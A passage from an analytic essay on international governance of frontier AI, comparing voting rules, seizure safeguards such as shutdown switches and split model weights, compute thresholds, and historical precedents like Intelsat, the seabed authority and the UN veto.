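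All of these rules give votes to governments. Another approach gives the decision to people who do not represent a government at all.

The political scientist Hélène Landemore argues for a global citizens' assembly on AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), which she wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag, which feeds them all for days. Any of them could leave and catch a hare alone, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag and would take the hare only for fear that someone else will leave first.

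If the race is like this, the companies and governments involved would slow down if they trusted one another to do the same. They would need a way to verify one another's conduct and a witness they all found credible, but not a world authority to force them. Inspectors hired by the companies to apply the companies' own standards cannot reassure a rival government. The two writers propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

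The argument is weaker if the race is not a stag hunt, in which each government does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. A government might prefer to race alone if it believed it could win and that winning would give it lasting control over everyone else. An assembly could not change that preference by assuring it that the others would cooperate.

Landemore and Tang do not ask for a pooled monopoly, and they doubt that a single power has to control the frontier. But a citizens' assembly could also make or review a pooled body's largest decisions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes two tasks that would suit an assembly and would not require its members to run a laboratory. Members could set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency, and could later judge whether those officials had acted legitimately.

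The Global Citizens' Assembly is a small existing version of this, for other subjects. Its account, *The Civic Assembly*, describes how the organisers found 105 members in September 2025. An algorithm picked random points on a map of the world's population, so that everyone had a nearly equal chance of being chosen, subject to limits on the number from any one country or region. The members came from 60 countries and met online twice a week for seven weeks, according to Democracy Without Borders.

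With 105 seats and 8.2 billion people, each person's chance of selection is about 1 in 78 million. Without the country limits, India could expect 19 seats, the United States 4, and Bhutan one seat in about every hundred assemblies. At least 133 UN members had nobody in the actual assembly. A lottery gives each person an equal chance of a seat but isn't designed to treat states as equals. India's government, which objected to the nuclear treaty on behalf of a state, could not count on any seats or instruct the members who filled them.

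Landemore's earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a three-stage plan. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI, and would produce a draft statement within months. People would then deliberate with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly convened by the United Nations. The global assembly could amend or replace the earlier results.

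The first stage would depend on the companies that its result is supposed to guide. Landemore admits that these companies' users may not represent humanity, and that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the people whose views they would summarise. She answers that early democratic constitutions also excluded most people, and that later generations corrected them. That is a reason to begin with an imperfect process, provided the later stages happen.

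The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it directly. States that refused to take part could lose access to joint research or favourable supplies of chips. The states that make the chips would have to impose that penalty, so enforcement would still depend on a few governments even if the principles came from everyone.

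### Writing the rules in a constituent assembly

The activist Rufo Guerreschi wants to change who writes the treaty. Usually, powerful states agree on a text and then invite others to sign it. His Harnessing AI Risk Initiative would instead copy the process that produced the United States constitution. Two states called a small meeting in 1786, and a convention drafted the text by majority vote the following year. Under the initiative, seven or more diverse states would start the process, others would join, and an assembly would write the charter of a new organisation with its own AI laboratory.

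Citizens would directly elect 20 per cent of the delegates, and a lottery would choose another 5 per cent. Votes would depend mainly on population and economic output. The weight of output would fall to zero as literacy and internet access became nearly universal in the member states.

Suppose population and output each counted for half at the start. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and 26 per cent of its output, so its weight would be about 15 per cent. China's would be about 17 per cent and India's about 11. Once output stopped counting, India would have 18 per cent and the United States 4. The weighting would therefore shift from reflecting power to reflecting population. But rich members would lose votes as poorer ones made progress, which gives them a reason to delay the programme or stay out.

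The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* promises that states and companies can take part "on equal footing", but it would give temporary advantages to the first seven to join. It would limit private funders, partly through non-voting shares.

Guerreschi has since gone further in favouring the large powers, arguing in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025) that the assembly should be adapted to "geopolitical realism" by giving the United States, China and other strong states more decision-making power and a larger part of the wealth. By 2026 his campaign was trying to persuade Donald Trump to lead a treaty together with Xi Jinping. Guerreschi wrote that "it is all in the hands of two men" and that a treaty signed by a hundred other countries would not matter without them.

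## Who controls the facilities, the models and access to them

All of these voting rules depend on governments accepting the result when they lose a vote. A government with the data centres on its territory can instead send in troops and run the machines itself.

### A seizure after a breakthrough

Suppose Intelsat for AGI trains a model that can do most AI research without human help. The United States wants to deploy it immediately. Four other founders vote against deployment, which is enough to block it under the rule in MacAskill's main text. The American government then sends troops into the project's data centres in the United States and orders the staff to keep working under its direction.

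The other founders would have a good legal case, since the draft treaty makes the common body the owner of the models, but no court could make the American government return the machines.

In Forethought's plan, MacAskill proposes shutdown switches and divided model weights as safeguards against an American takeover after the creation of AGI. The draft treaty in his appendix includes neither. It specifies only that half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

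### Facilities in several countries

Spreading the data centres would stop the United States from capturing all of them. The other founders would keep half the chips, and could continue the work if they also had a copy of the weights.

Half the project would still be well worth seizing. If the project's training runs were three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt, half its chips could support runs 1.5 to 5 times larger than the companies' in the same time. The American government could also take over commercial data centres on its territory, which the project would not own.

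If both sides ended up with the model, they would probably race each other, and the monopoly was supposed to prevent a race.

### Shutdown switches

The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If American troops seized the buildings, the switches, if they worked, could keep the machines from running.

The plan does not specify how many founders would have to act together to halt the project. If one were enough, New Zealand could halt it during a trade dispute, and so could anyone who hacked or blackmailed New Zealand's government. If all nine had to agree, the United States could seize control of the project and then veto a halt. Requiring any three of the nine to agree would avoid both problems.

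A switch that sends an "off" command fails if the host cuts the cable first. Chips that need fresh permission every few hours, and stop when none arrives, would be safer because the host would have to defeat protections inside the chips to keep them running. But an ordinary network failure could then stop everything that relied on the model.

Even a perfect shutdown switch affects only the machines connected to it. If American officials had already copied the model's weights to a commercial data centre, the model could still run there after the other founders used the switch.

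### Weights that no founder can unlock alone

MacAskill would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key this way in 1979. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points determine a curve described by a polynomial of degree five. The project would hide the key in such a curve and give each founder one point. Any six founders could recover the key, but five who pooled their points would learn nothing about it.

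This would divide power among the founders much more equally than the votes do. The United States would hold one of the nine shares of the key, and six other founders could unlock the model without it.

The protection works well for a model in storage, such as one that the founders had agreed not to deploy. But chips need the decrypted weights to run a model, and training constantly changes them. In the seizure scenario, the troops arrive just after a breakthrough, when the weights may well be in the machines' memory in usable form. Protected memory would make them harder to copy, but a government that held the building could keep trying for months. MacAskill includes the measure only "if technically feasible".

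Encryption also doesn't protect the training method. If the engineers who trained the model were in the United States, they might be able to train it again on the captured chips.

### A neutral site and a mixed staff

MAGIC relies on a neutral location instead. If the laboratory were in Singapore, neither the US nor the Chinese government could take it over simply by ordering its own officials to do so. Either could still threaten Singapore or cut off the laboratory's supply of chips. Singapore's government could also seize the laboratory, but it would struggle to keep it running if both superpowers objected.

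A small country may not have enough electricity either. Singapore's average demand is between six and seven gigawatts, and companies now plan single AI campuses that would use a gigawatt or more. A country like Singapore might be able to power a slow, cautious laboratory like MAGIC, but probably not the much larger training runs MacAskill proposes. He puts half the computing power in the United States partly because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand.

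Hausenloy and colleagues propose keeping MAGIC's sensitive systems off the internet. That would make a foreign-held switch harder to build, because its signal would need another way into the building.

A multinational staff would also help, because foreign scientists might notice preparations for a seizure, warn their governments and refuse to work for the new management. But MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments for security, so each would see only a small part of the project. Their refusal would also matter less once AI did most of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next generation.

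### What exists in 2026

| Safeguard | What people already do | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities in several countries | Companies run data centres around the world | Several governments jointly training frontier models across them |
| Shutdown switches | Operators can turn off their own data centres | A switch that foreign governments can use against a hostile host |
| Divided weights | Organisations split cryptographic keys | Hiding weights from a government that holds the running chips |
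| Neutral site | Countries share laboratories such as CERN | Sharing one whose work could decide the balance of power |
| Multinational staff | CERN and ITER employ them | Relying on them to resist a seizure |

Research on chips that enforce rules by themselves is at an early stage. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write that substantial further research is needed into whether such controls are feasible and what drawbacks they have. Scher and colleagues propose developing tamper-resistant checks over time, but expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first.

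Auditing is closer to practical use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and the chip-hours it used. They argue that companies could cheat this basic method too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. Anthropic plans to voluntarily let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company.

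Auditors might detect a seizure early but could not stop it. The other founders would then have to rely on withholding chips and chipmaking equipment, which would work slowly because the seized chips would keep running. With present technology, the votes would therefore constrain the United States mainly while it still needed the other founders' supplies and staff, before the breakthrough.

### Contractors, clearances and withheld results

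The United States might not need to seize anything to gain control. The contractors MacAskill suggests are all American except Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. All the founders would have a say in choosing the contractor, but the United States could use its simple majority to give the contractor most of its daily instructions.

The common body would own the finished models, but much of the skill needed to make them, such as knowing how to rescue a failing training run, would stay with the contractor's employees. If the contract ended, the other members would own a model they might not know how to improve. Hiring companies from several countries would spread that knowledge, though it would also give spies more places to steal it from.

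Security clearances could make even the founders unequal. The four founders from the chip supply chain are outside the Five Eyes alliance, so they might have the same switches as Britain but know less about when to use them. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would vet MAGIC's scientists. If the host country's security service vetted them, that country could keep out any scientist it disliked.

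MAGIC's secrecy about its findings would also weaken a member's vote, because a government that cannot see the safety tests has to trust the governments that can. Anthropic intends to give its outside evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. A common body could give similar access to evaluators chosen by each voting member, though this would increase the risk of leaks.

### What good standing gives an outsider

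Countries that did not buy into Intelsat for AGI would deal with it mainly as customers. A country in good standing could pay to use the models through an API, which lets its software send requests to a model on the supplier's computers and receive the answers. The body would choose which models to offer, and the country would never hold the weights.

A country in good standing that is not a member apparently could not buy the best chips. The draft treaty makes the right to buy Nvidia's H100 "or better" an extra benefit for members. Without chips at least as good as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, the country would have difficulty running an advanced model at home even if someone gave it one.

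Members could end a country's good standing by a two-thirds vote, for example over a cyberattack. It is often hard to prove who carried out such an attack, and the draft provides no hearing, notice period or appeal.

Suppose Kenya's hospitals and tax offices have come to depend on the models, and members then accuse Kenya of attacking a Dutch company's computers. If the vote goes against Kenya, it loses the models, its AI trade, its income from the project and the members' promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Kenya would lose that promise when it most needs it, during a dispute with the countries that made it.

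Neighbouring states with no part in the dispute might have to help impose the penalties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar proposal in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

Dennis and colleagues warn that an arrangement can be favourable at first and become coercive later, once a country relies on AI systems that its suppliers can threaten to withdraw. If the suppliers break their promises, a country that planned around those promises may be more vulnerable than it was before. They also warn that forbidding recipients to develop competing models could prevent them from developing their own abilities. Recipients must accept a condition of this kind to remain in good standing, at least for the largest models.

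Defenders of the plan can answer that countries already depend on suppliers. Dennis and colleagues counted seven UN member states where ChatGPT was unavailable in January 2025, and nine where Claude was. Under the plan, cutting a country off would take a two-thirds vote, which is harder to obtain than a decision by one company's managers.

Today a country that loses one supplier can turn to another, or download a model whose weights are public. Dennis and colleagues note that in early 2025 most of the world could use freely downloadable models close to the frontier. Because nobody can take such a model back, it is useful to a country that fears being cut off, but dangerous if it can help someone build a weapon. A monopoly that releases no weights reduces this danger by making every customer depend on it.

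One test of whether a country has ownership or is dependent is what it would keep if it lost the vote. A member would still have the chips it had already bought and the people it had trained to use them, while a country in good standing would lose everything the plan had given it, because even its equity depends on its status.

The drafters could improve these terms considerably by requiring a year's notice and a ruling by an independent panel, or by letting each country keep an older, weaker model running on its own chips. Dennis and colleagues think commitment and accountability mechanisms will probably be necessary. At the end of 2025, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI governance still lacked systematic mechanisms for sharing benefits.

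### Where the ban should start

A monopoly also depends on nobody else building an equivalent system. MAGIC would forbid outside training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while Intelsat for AGI would require its permission only above 10²⁷ FLOP.

New figures from Anthropic make the higher threshold look much too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include some models that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

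We can roughly estimate what each threshold means in practice by assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training and costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Training compute | Cost | H100s needed for 90 days | Models in relation to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MAGIC) | $1.4 million | About 320 | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and GPT-4 are above it |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | About 32,000 | Most 2026 Claude models are below it |
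| 10²⁷ FLOP (Intelsat for AGI) | $1.4 billion | About 320,000 | All of the models above are below it |

MacAskill's oversight rule covers only models above a computation threshold. Inspectors could find 320,000 chips fairly easily, but by then they would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. They could also miss a model able to automate AI research, which is MacAskill's main worry. A company that built such a model with a tenth of the computation would not need permission.

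The common body could lower its threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has proposed since June 2026 that governments regulate large developers' models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. The company did not propose a ban at that level, but co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models.

MAGIC's threshold would cover far more models, including some that anyone can already download. It would be hard to enforce, because a few hundred chips are enough to exceed it and are easy to hide. Scher and colleagues, who use the same ceiling, would therefore forbid groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the rate assumed here, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

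Better algorithms would weaken even this limit. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it falls 27-fold in three years. A training run just below 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 could then match the abilities produced by a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, which is more than GPT-4 used. Each time MAGIC lowered the threshold to keep up, inspectors would also have to cover smaller and cheaper groups of chips.

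Limits on single training runs also do not cover most of what AI companies do with their chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost little more than 1 per cent of that. If auditors missed 6 per cent of spending on this scale, a company could hide about $600 million in a quarter, enough for four such runs.

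AI companies are discussing measures that follow ability more closely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He points out, however, that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A model could therefore become much more capable without its loss changing. Inspectors would also need a company's cooperation to measure loss, whereas they can find many chips through sales records and electricity use.

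### How leaks restore the ranks

Anthropic's figures also worried people who want to slow AI down by agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Plan A, the proposal for mutual verification between governments, would publish new training methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every group of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less computation than the planners thought, unmonitored chips become dangerous sooner. Another reader concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause would have to be shorter. A third, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation dangerous abilities require, and guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0, a more powerful model, might take 10²⁶ FLOP even with the latest methods.

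Some advanced AI development could legally remain outside the international body. With a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, American companies could keep building models like those of 2026 and keep all the profits. Kenya would have the same right on paper, but as a country in good standing it could not buy the chips needed to exercise that right. Members would pool only the training runs above the threshold, and much of the existing frontier would stay with the companies that already led it. A high threshold can therefore work much like the licence that India's delegate objected to in 1967, although it names no beneficiaries.

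A low threshold would instead encourage secret violations, and countries differ greatly in their ability to cheat and to catch cheats. The United States and China have the most chips and researchers to hide, and large intelligence services to watch each other. A small country that obeyed the ban would have to trust that they were obeying it too. If either superpower secretly had a better model, the small country would have a vote in, and dividends from, a body that no longer led the field.

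Many governments could find $140 million for a secret training run, so cheating would not be limited to the superpowers. Such a run might narrow the gap between a rich country and the two leaders. Countries that could not afford one would remain behind and share the danger from every new secret project.

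## Whether an unequal start becomes more equal or hardens

States that join a common AI body on poor terms may hope to improve them later. MacAskill encourages this hope by calling his plan's terms temporary, like those of its model, Intelsat, in 1964. Intelsat's members later renegotiated, and the American share of the votes fell. The International Seabed Authority's terms, however, started fairly equal and became less so, and the UN Security Council has kept its five vetoes since 1945.

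### Intelsat's first terms

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it chose an international one, largely to win support abroad against the Soviet Union, according to Forethought. The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the first talks because it expected them to demand one vote per country. European governments negotiated as a bloc, and the Americans insisted on adding Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

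Votes followed each country's expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, counted too, which raised the American figure. The United States started with 61 per cent, according to the annex in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Later members could take at most 17 per cent between them, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent, but that would have let it fall just under half.)

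The United States could therefore carry ordinary decisions by itself. On fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, it needed another 12.5 votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so some Europeans had to agree. But if a dispute over the first global system's design, budget, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 more votes. Those three countries had exactly that many, so a united Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them.

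An American company, COMSAT, managed the system, choosing most contractors and running the satellites. It also cast the American votes on the committee that supervised it.

In return, the other members got a promise of new terms. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the parties would try to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. The new terms had to give every party a chance to help set general policy. However, under Article XV the interim agreement stayed in force until it was replaced, so the United States would keep its majority if the talks failed.

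### What changed in 1973

In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of the talks, recalls that they took 27 months. The new terms, set out in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in February 1973, three years late.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
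| American votes | 61%, and never below about 50.6% | In line with use, up to 40% |
| Important decisions | The United States plus 12.5 votes | Two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or all the governors except three |
| One vote per state | Nowhere | In an Assembly of all member states |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a six-year transition |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, after consultation |

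The Assembly was the most equal part of the new structure but had limited power. It normally met every two years, and on many subjects it could only make recommendations. It decided on amendments and confirmed the choice of director general, but the Board of Governors controlled the budget, the contracts and the satellites.

Changes to the Board mattered more. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still block a decision that needed two-thirds of them. But a decision also passed if all but three governors agreed, regardless of how many votes those three held. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule the United States, which needed three allies to block them.

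Intelsat also gave countries with small investments a better chance of a seat than Forethought's plan for AI does, which requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. Five countries from the same region could form a group and send a governor, however little they had invested, although the number of such groups was limited. Intelsat's investment shares also followed actual use, so a country that used the satellites more gained votes without renegotiating the treaty.

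Intelsat's cap would reduce the American share in MacAskill's figures from 52 to 40 per cent. Intelsat divided any excess equally among the other governors, so on a board of 31 each would gain 0.4 of a percentage point. The United States would then need partners even for ordinary decisions.

### Why the United States accepted less power

The United States did not offer these terms at first. In 1967 it proposed an Assembly "generally of low key importance" and wanted to keep COMSAT as manager, according to the position paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*.

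By the time the conference began in 1969, though, the United States was getting what it had wanted most from Intelsat, a system of high-orbit satellites that could serve poor countries with fairly simple ground stations. AT&T, the company most likely to have built a network otherwise, had been working on a design that would mainly have served rich countries. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, so control over later decisions was worth less to the United States.

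American negotiators had also expected their technical lead to shrink, so they tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The agreement helped other members learn by letting them use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment. The rule excluded anything to do with launch rockets.

Membership had also grown, from about eleven countries at the start to 69 when the talks began and 79 when they ended. A global network needed ground stations in all these countries. Washburn says COMSAT's managers recognised that a more international organisation was inevitable and concentrated on how the change would happen. He was speaking to COMSAT's own history project, so he may have been generous about the company's motives. The settlement was also good for COMSAT, which would manage most of the system for six more years and could hope for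 contracts after that.

The United States gave up its majority while European competition was still only a prospect. Europe had no satellite network of its own and depended on American rockets to launch one, so the two sides argued at length over when the United States would help. One letter in the U.S. State Department's records concerns what would happen if the Assembly failed to reach a two-thirds majority in favour of a separate system. The American delegation thought this would count as a rejection, which affected the assurances Washington had given European governments. France and Germany launched a regional satellite, Symphonie, in 1974, but on an American rocket. Europe did not have its own launcher, Ariane, until 1979, and the first satellite of its regional network, Eutelsat, followed in 1983.

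Competition from regional satellites and then undersea fibre-optic cables weakened Intelsat by taking business on its busiest routes. Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same service, so price cuts on those routes also lowered prices for developing countries, and rich members lost interest in supporting the arrangement. A U.S. Senate committee wanted to privatise Intelsat as quickly as possible, while noting that the United States "can influence, but not control" it. The members privatised it in 2001. Developing countries had won an equal vote in the Assembly, but after privatisation the Assembly's members no longer owned the satellites.

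### The seabed, where equality came first

In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed beyond national waters to be the common heritage of mankind. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, put an International Seabed Authority in charge of the seabed's minerals. The Authority would have its own mining arm, the Enterprise, to mine on behalf of everyone.

Many developing countries had wanted the Enterprise to be the only miner. As a compromise, the convention also let companies and states mine under contract. Each applicant from a rich country had to find two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority would reserve one of them for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Contractors could also have to sell the Enterprise their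 technology.

Ronald Reagan's government refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and Britain and West Germany did not sign it either. The United States already had a 1980 law for licensing its own companies to mine the seabed in international waters. It agreed with several allies to respect one another's claims, under what became known as the "reciprocating states" regime.

The convention was about to take effect without most of the countries that had the money and technology for mining, so in 1994 governments rewrote the seabed rules. Members no longer had to finance a mine for the Enterprise, which would have to begin mining through joint ventures, and contractors no longer had to transfer technology. Governments also dropped a planned review conference that could have changed the rules for every member.

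The voting rules moved in the same direction. Every member has one vote in the Authority's Assembly, but on most important matters the Assembly can act only on recommendations from a Council of 36. If the Council fails to reach consensus, a majority of any one of its interest groups can now block a decision. The groups for the largest consumers and the largest investors have only four members each, so three states can be enough to block one. The 1994 terms reserved a seat in the consumer group for the United States, which still has not joined.

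These concessions brought in most other industrial countries, but the Enterprise has never mined anything. The promise to developing countries has also had some odd results. According to ASIL Insights (2025), Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources, which belongs to The Metals Company of Canada. Greenpeace International (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, objects that this corporate group has used such links to get access to areas reserved for developing countries.

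In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered American officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, and within days The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to mine in the Pacific. ASIL Insights describes the order as a continuation of the old reciprocating-states policy. Mondaq's *Deep sea mining in 2026* reports that the Authority has been investigating whether companies are bypassing its rules this way. Greenpeace International reports that subsidiaries of The Metals Company are suing the Authority over the investigation.

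By October 2026, companies had sought or received American rights to an area of the main Pacific mining zone about half as large as the area the Authority had assigned there in 25 years, according to a Mongabay analysis in The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Some of the claims overlap areas the Authority is holding for developing countries.

Conservation groups have sued over the US government's decision to certify The Metals Company's exploration application (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

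Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, and American permits may not make it a safe investment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* quotes a 2017 U.S. government notice that a company's domestic rights "are not secured internationally". Still, the United States, the most powerful country outside the common body, has a way to mine without going through that body, and the 1994 concessions did not remove that option.

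### Why the veto has lasted

At San Francisco in 1945, many smaller states disliked the great powers' demand for a veto. Australia led an attempt to remove it from decisions about settling disputes peacefully. Ten delegations voted for the amendment, twenty voted against, and fifteen abstained.

The great powers had made clear that there would be no organisation without the veto. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show the other delegates what they would be doing if they defeated the veto. The threat was credible because the US Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations. Small states also had little use for a security organisation that the states with the strongest armies had not joined, or for one that might order them into a war against a great power.

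They did get some concessions, including a General Assembly that could discuss almost anything and a promise to consider a conference on revising the Charter after ten years. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold the conference, but it has never taken place.

Even if it had, it could not have removed the veto without the consent of the states that held it. Two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify any amendment. In *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?*, Yokota (2026) warns against assuming that majority support for reform removes this requirement.

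The Council's one enlargement shows what its five permanent members will accept. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to raise the number of elected members from six to ten. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained, but by 1965 all five had ratified the change. It left their vetoes intact, but a proposal that all five support now needs the votes of four elected members instead of two.

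The other members also disagree about what should replace the present system. India wants a permanent seat and argues that new permanent members without a veto would be second-class (Daily Pioneer, *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"*, 2026). Pakistan wants the veto abolished or restricted and opposes giving it to anyone else (Geo News, *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power*, 2026).

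IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the General Assembly again passed the talks on Security Council reform on to its next session. India complained in October that seventeen rounds had produced nothing. It blamed an Italian-led group that includes Pakistan for creating a "disguised, de facto veto" by insisting on consensus (Prokerala, *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing*, 2026). The five permanent members hardly need to defend their privilege while the other members block one another's plans.

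### A date for new terms

The founders of Intelsat and the UN both promised to review their terms, but the old terms would continue unless members agreed on new ones. The promise helped at Intelsat because it forced the United States to call a conference when it had other reasons to compromise, but it changed very little at the UN. A date for talks is therefore useful, but it does not give weaker members much leverage by itself.

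To protect members other than the United States, MacAskill's treaty would need to specify what happens if members have not agreed on definitive terms by its deadline, which could be five years after AGI arrives. For example, the American share could fall automatically to 34 per cent, enough to give it a veto but not to control ordinary decisions. The United States would then have a reason to negotiate before the deadline, whereas under Intelsat's rule it could have gained by waiting.

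Ending the whole agreement on the deadline, as Finke's proposal for AI limits would allow, also puts pressure on everybody. But if the treaty bans dangerous development, ending it would free every state to resume racing, so members might prefer to extend a bad bargain.

The amendment rule matters just as much. Under MacAskill's draft, amendments need two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 52 per cent can block any reduction in its own share. An automatic reduction written into the original treaty would avoid this problem, provided the United States could not amend it alone. As the voting figures showed, the United States might have the two-thirds needed to do so in the project's first years.

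The date should also come before AGI. Intelsat's members renegotiated once the satellites worked, but working satellites did not let the United States do without its partners, and AGI might. If the American share fell in steps during development, some power would shift while the American government still needed foreign chips, money and staff. This would also make the original offer less attractive to Washington, which may be why the plan leaves the change until later.

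### A lead that might grow

In 1964, giving up some later influence was a small concession for the United States because it expected to lose that influence anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make the same concession for AI if its dominance grows.

An intelligence explosion could harden an unequal start, because a country six months ahead would be the first to use better AI systems to do AI research and might then extend its lead. If progress slowed, or if other countries quickly learned the same methods, the lead would shrink, much as it did in satellites.

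As training became cheaper, more countries would be able to build advanced AI, but a pooled monopoly would ban them from doing so, and their engineers would have to learn inside the common body. Intelsat shared its inventions with members, while MAGIC would keep many of its findings secret. The secrecy may be necessary for safety, but it would tend to preserve the advantage of whichever country's companies and engineers did the work.

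Even if the leading state's lead shrinks, the body will not become more equal unless votes change with it. Britain and France have lost most of the relative power they had in 1945 and still hold their Security Council vetoes. Intelsat avoided this by linking votes to use. An AI body could do something similar, but use would be a bad measure for countries too poor to buy access. Basing votes partly on population and partly on use would at least let the balance change without the leading state's permission.

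### Who can manage without the common body

Intelsat's other members gained from the prospect of building their own systems. In the seabed negotiations, the United States and its allies had an alternative and used it to get better terms. In 1945 small states had no alternative to a UN with the great powers in it. In all three cases, the side that could more easily do without an agreement had the stronger position.

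In the mathematician John Nash's standard model of bargaining, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. If *T* is the total value of the deal and *a* and *b* are what the two sides could get without it, the first side receives *a* + (*T* − *a* − *b*)/2.

Suppose a joint AI project is worth 100 and the bargaining is between the United States and everyone else. The figures are invented.

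| Situation | US without a deal | Others without a deal | US gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone may build AI | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| The others have a better project of their own | 60 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| A ban stops the others but not the US | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| The same, but the others withhold chipmaking equipment | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| A ban stops everyone | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

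A ban that stops everyone is the best case in the table for the weaker side, because the United States also loses its alternative. This is a serious argument for a pooled monopoly. But if only the United States could break the ban, the others would be better off without one. The model also treats the others as a single bloc, which is optimistic given how India and Pakistan have behaved over the veto.

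Without AI of their own, other countries would depend on chipmaking equipment for their bargaining power. Forethought points out that this power could disappear if the United States built up its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The countries in the supply chain therefore have good reason to insist, before they sign, on firm terms for what happens later.

Rules on leaving the body would affect states just as unequally. Under the 1964 agreement, any member could leave Intelsat with three months' notice, though it still had to pay what it owed. If Kenya left an AI body with the same rule, it would lose the benefits of membership but remain under the ban, because MacAskill's ban also covers countries outside the treaty. If the United States left, it would take its companies and any computers on its territory, and the remaining members would have to decide whether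 they could enforce the ban against it.

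## Whether rival powers would join

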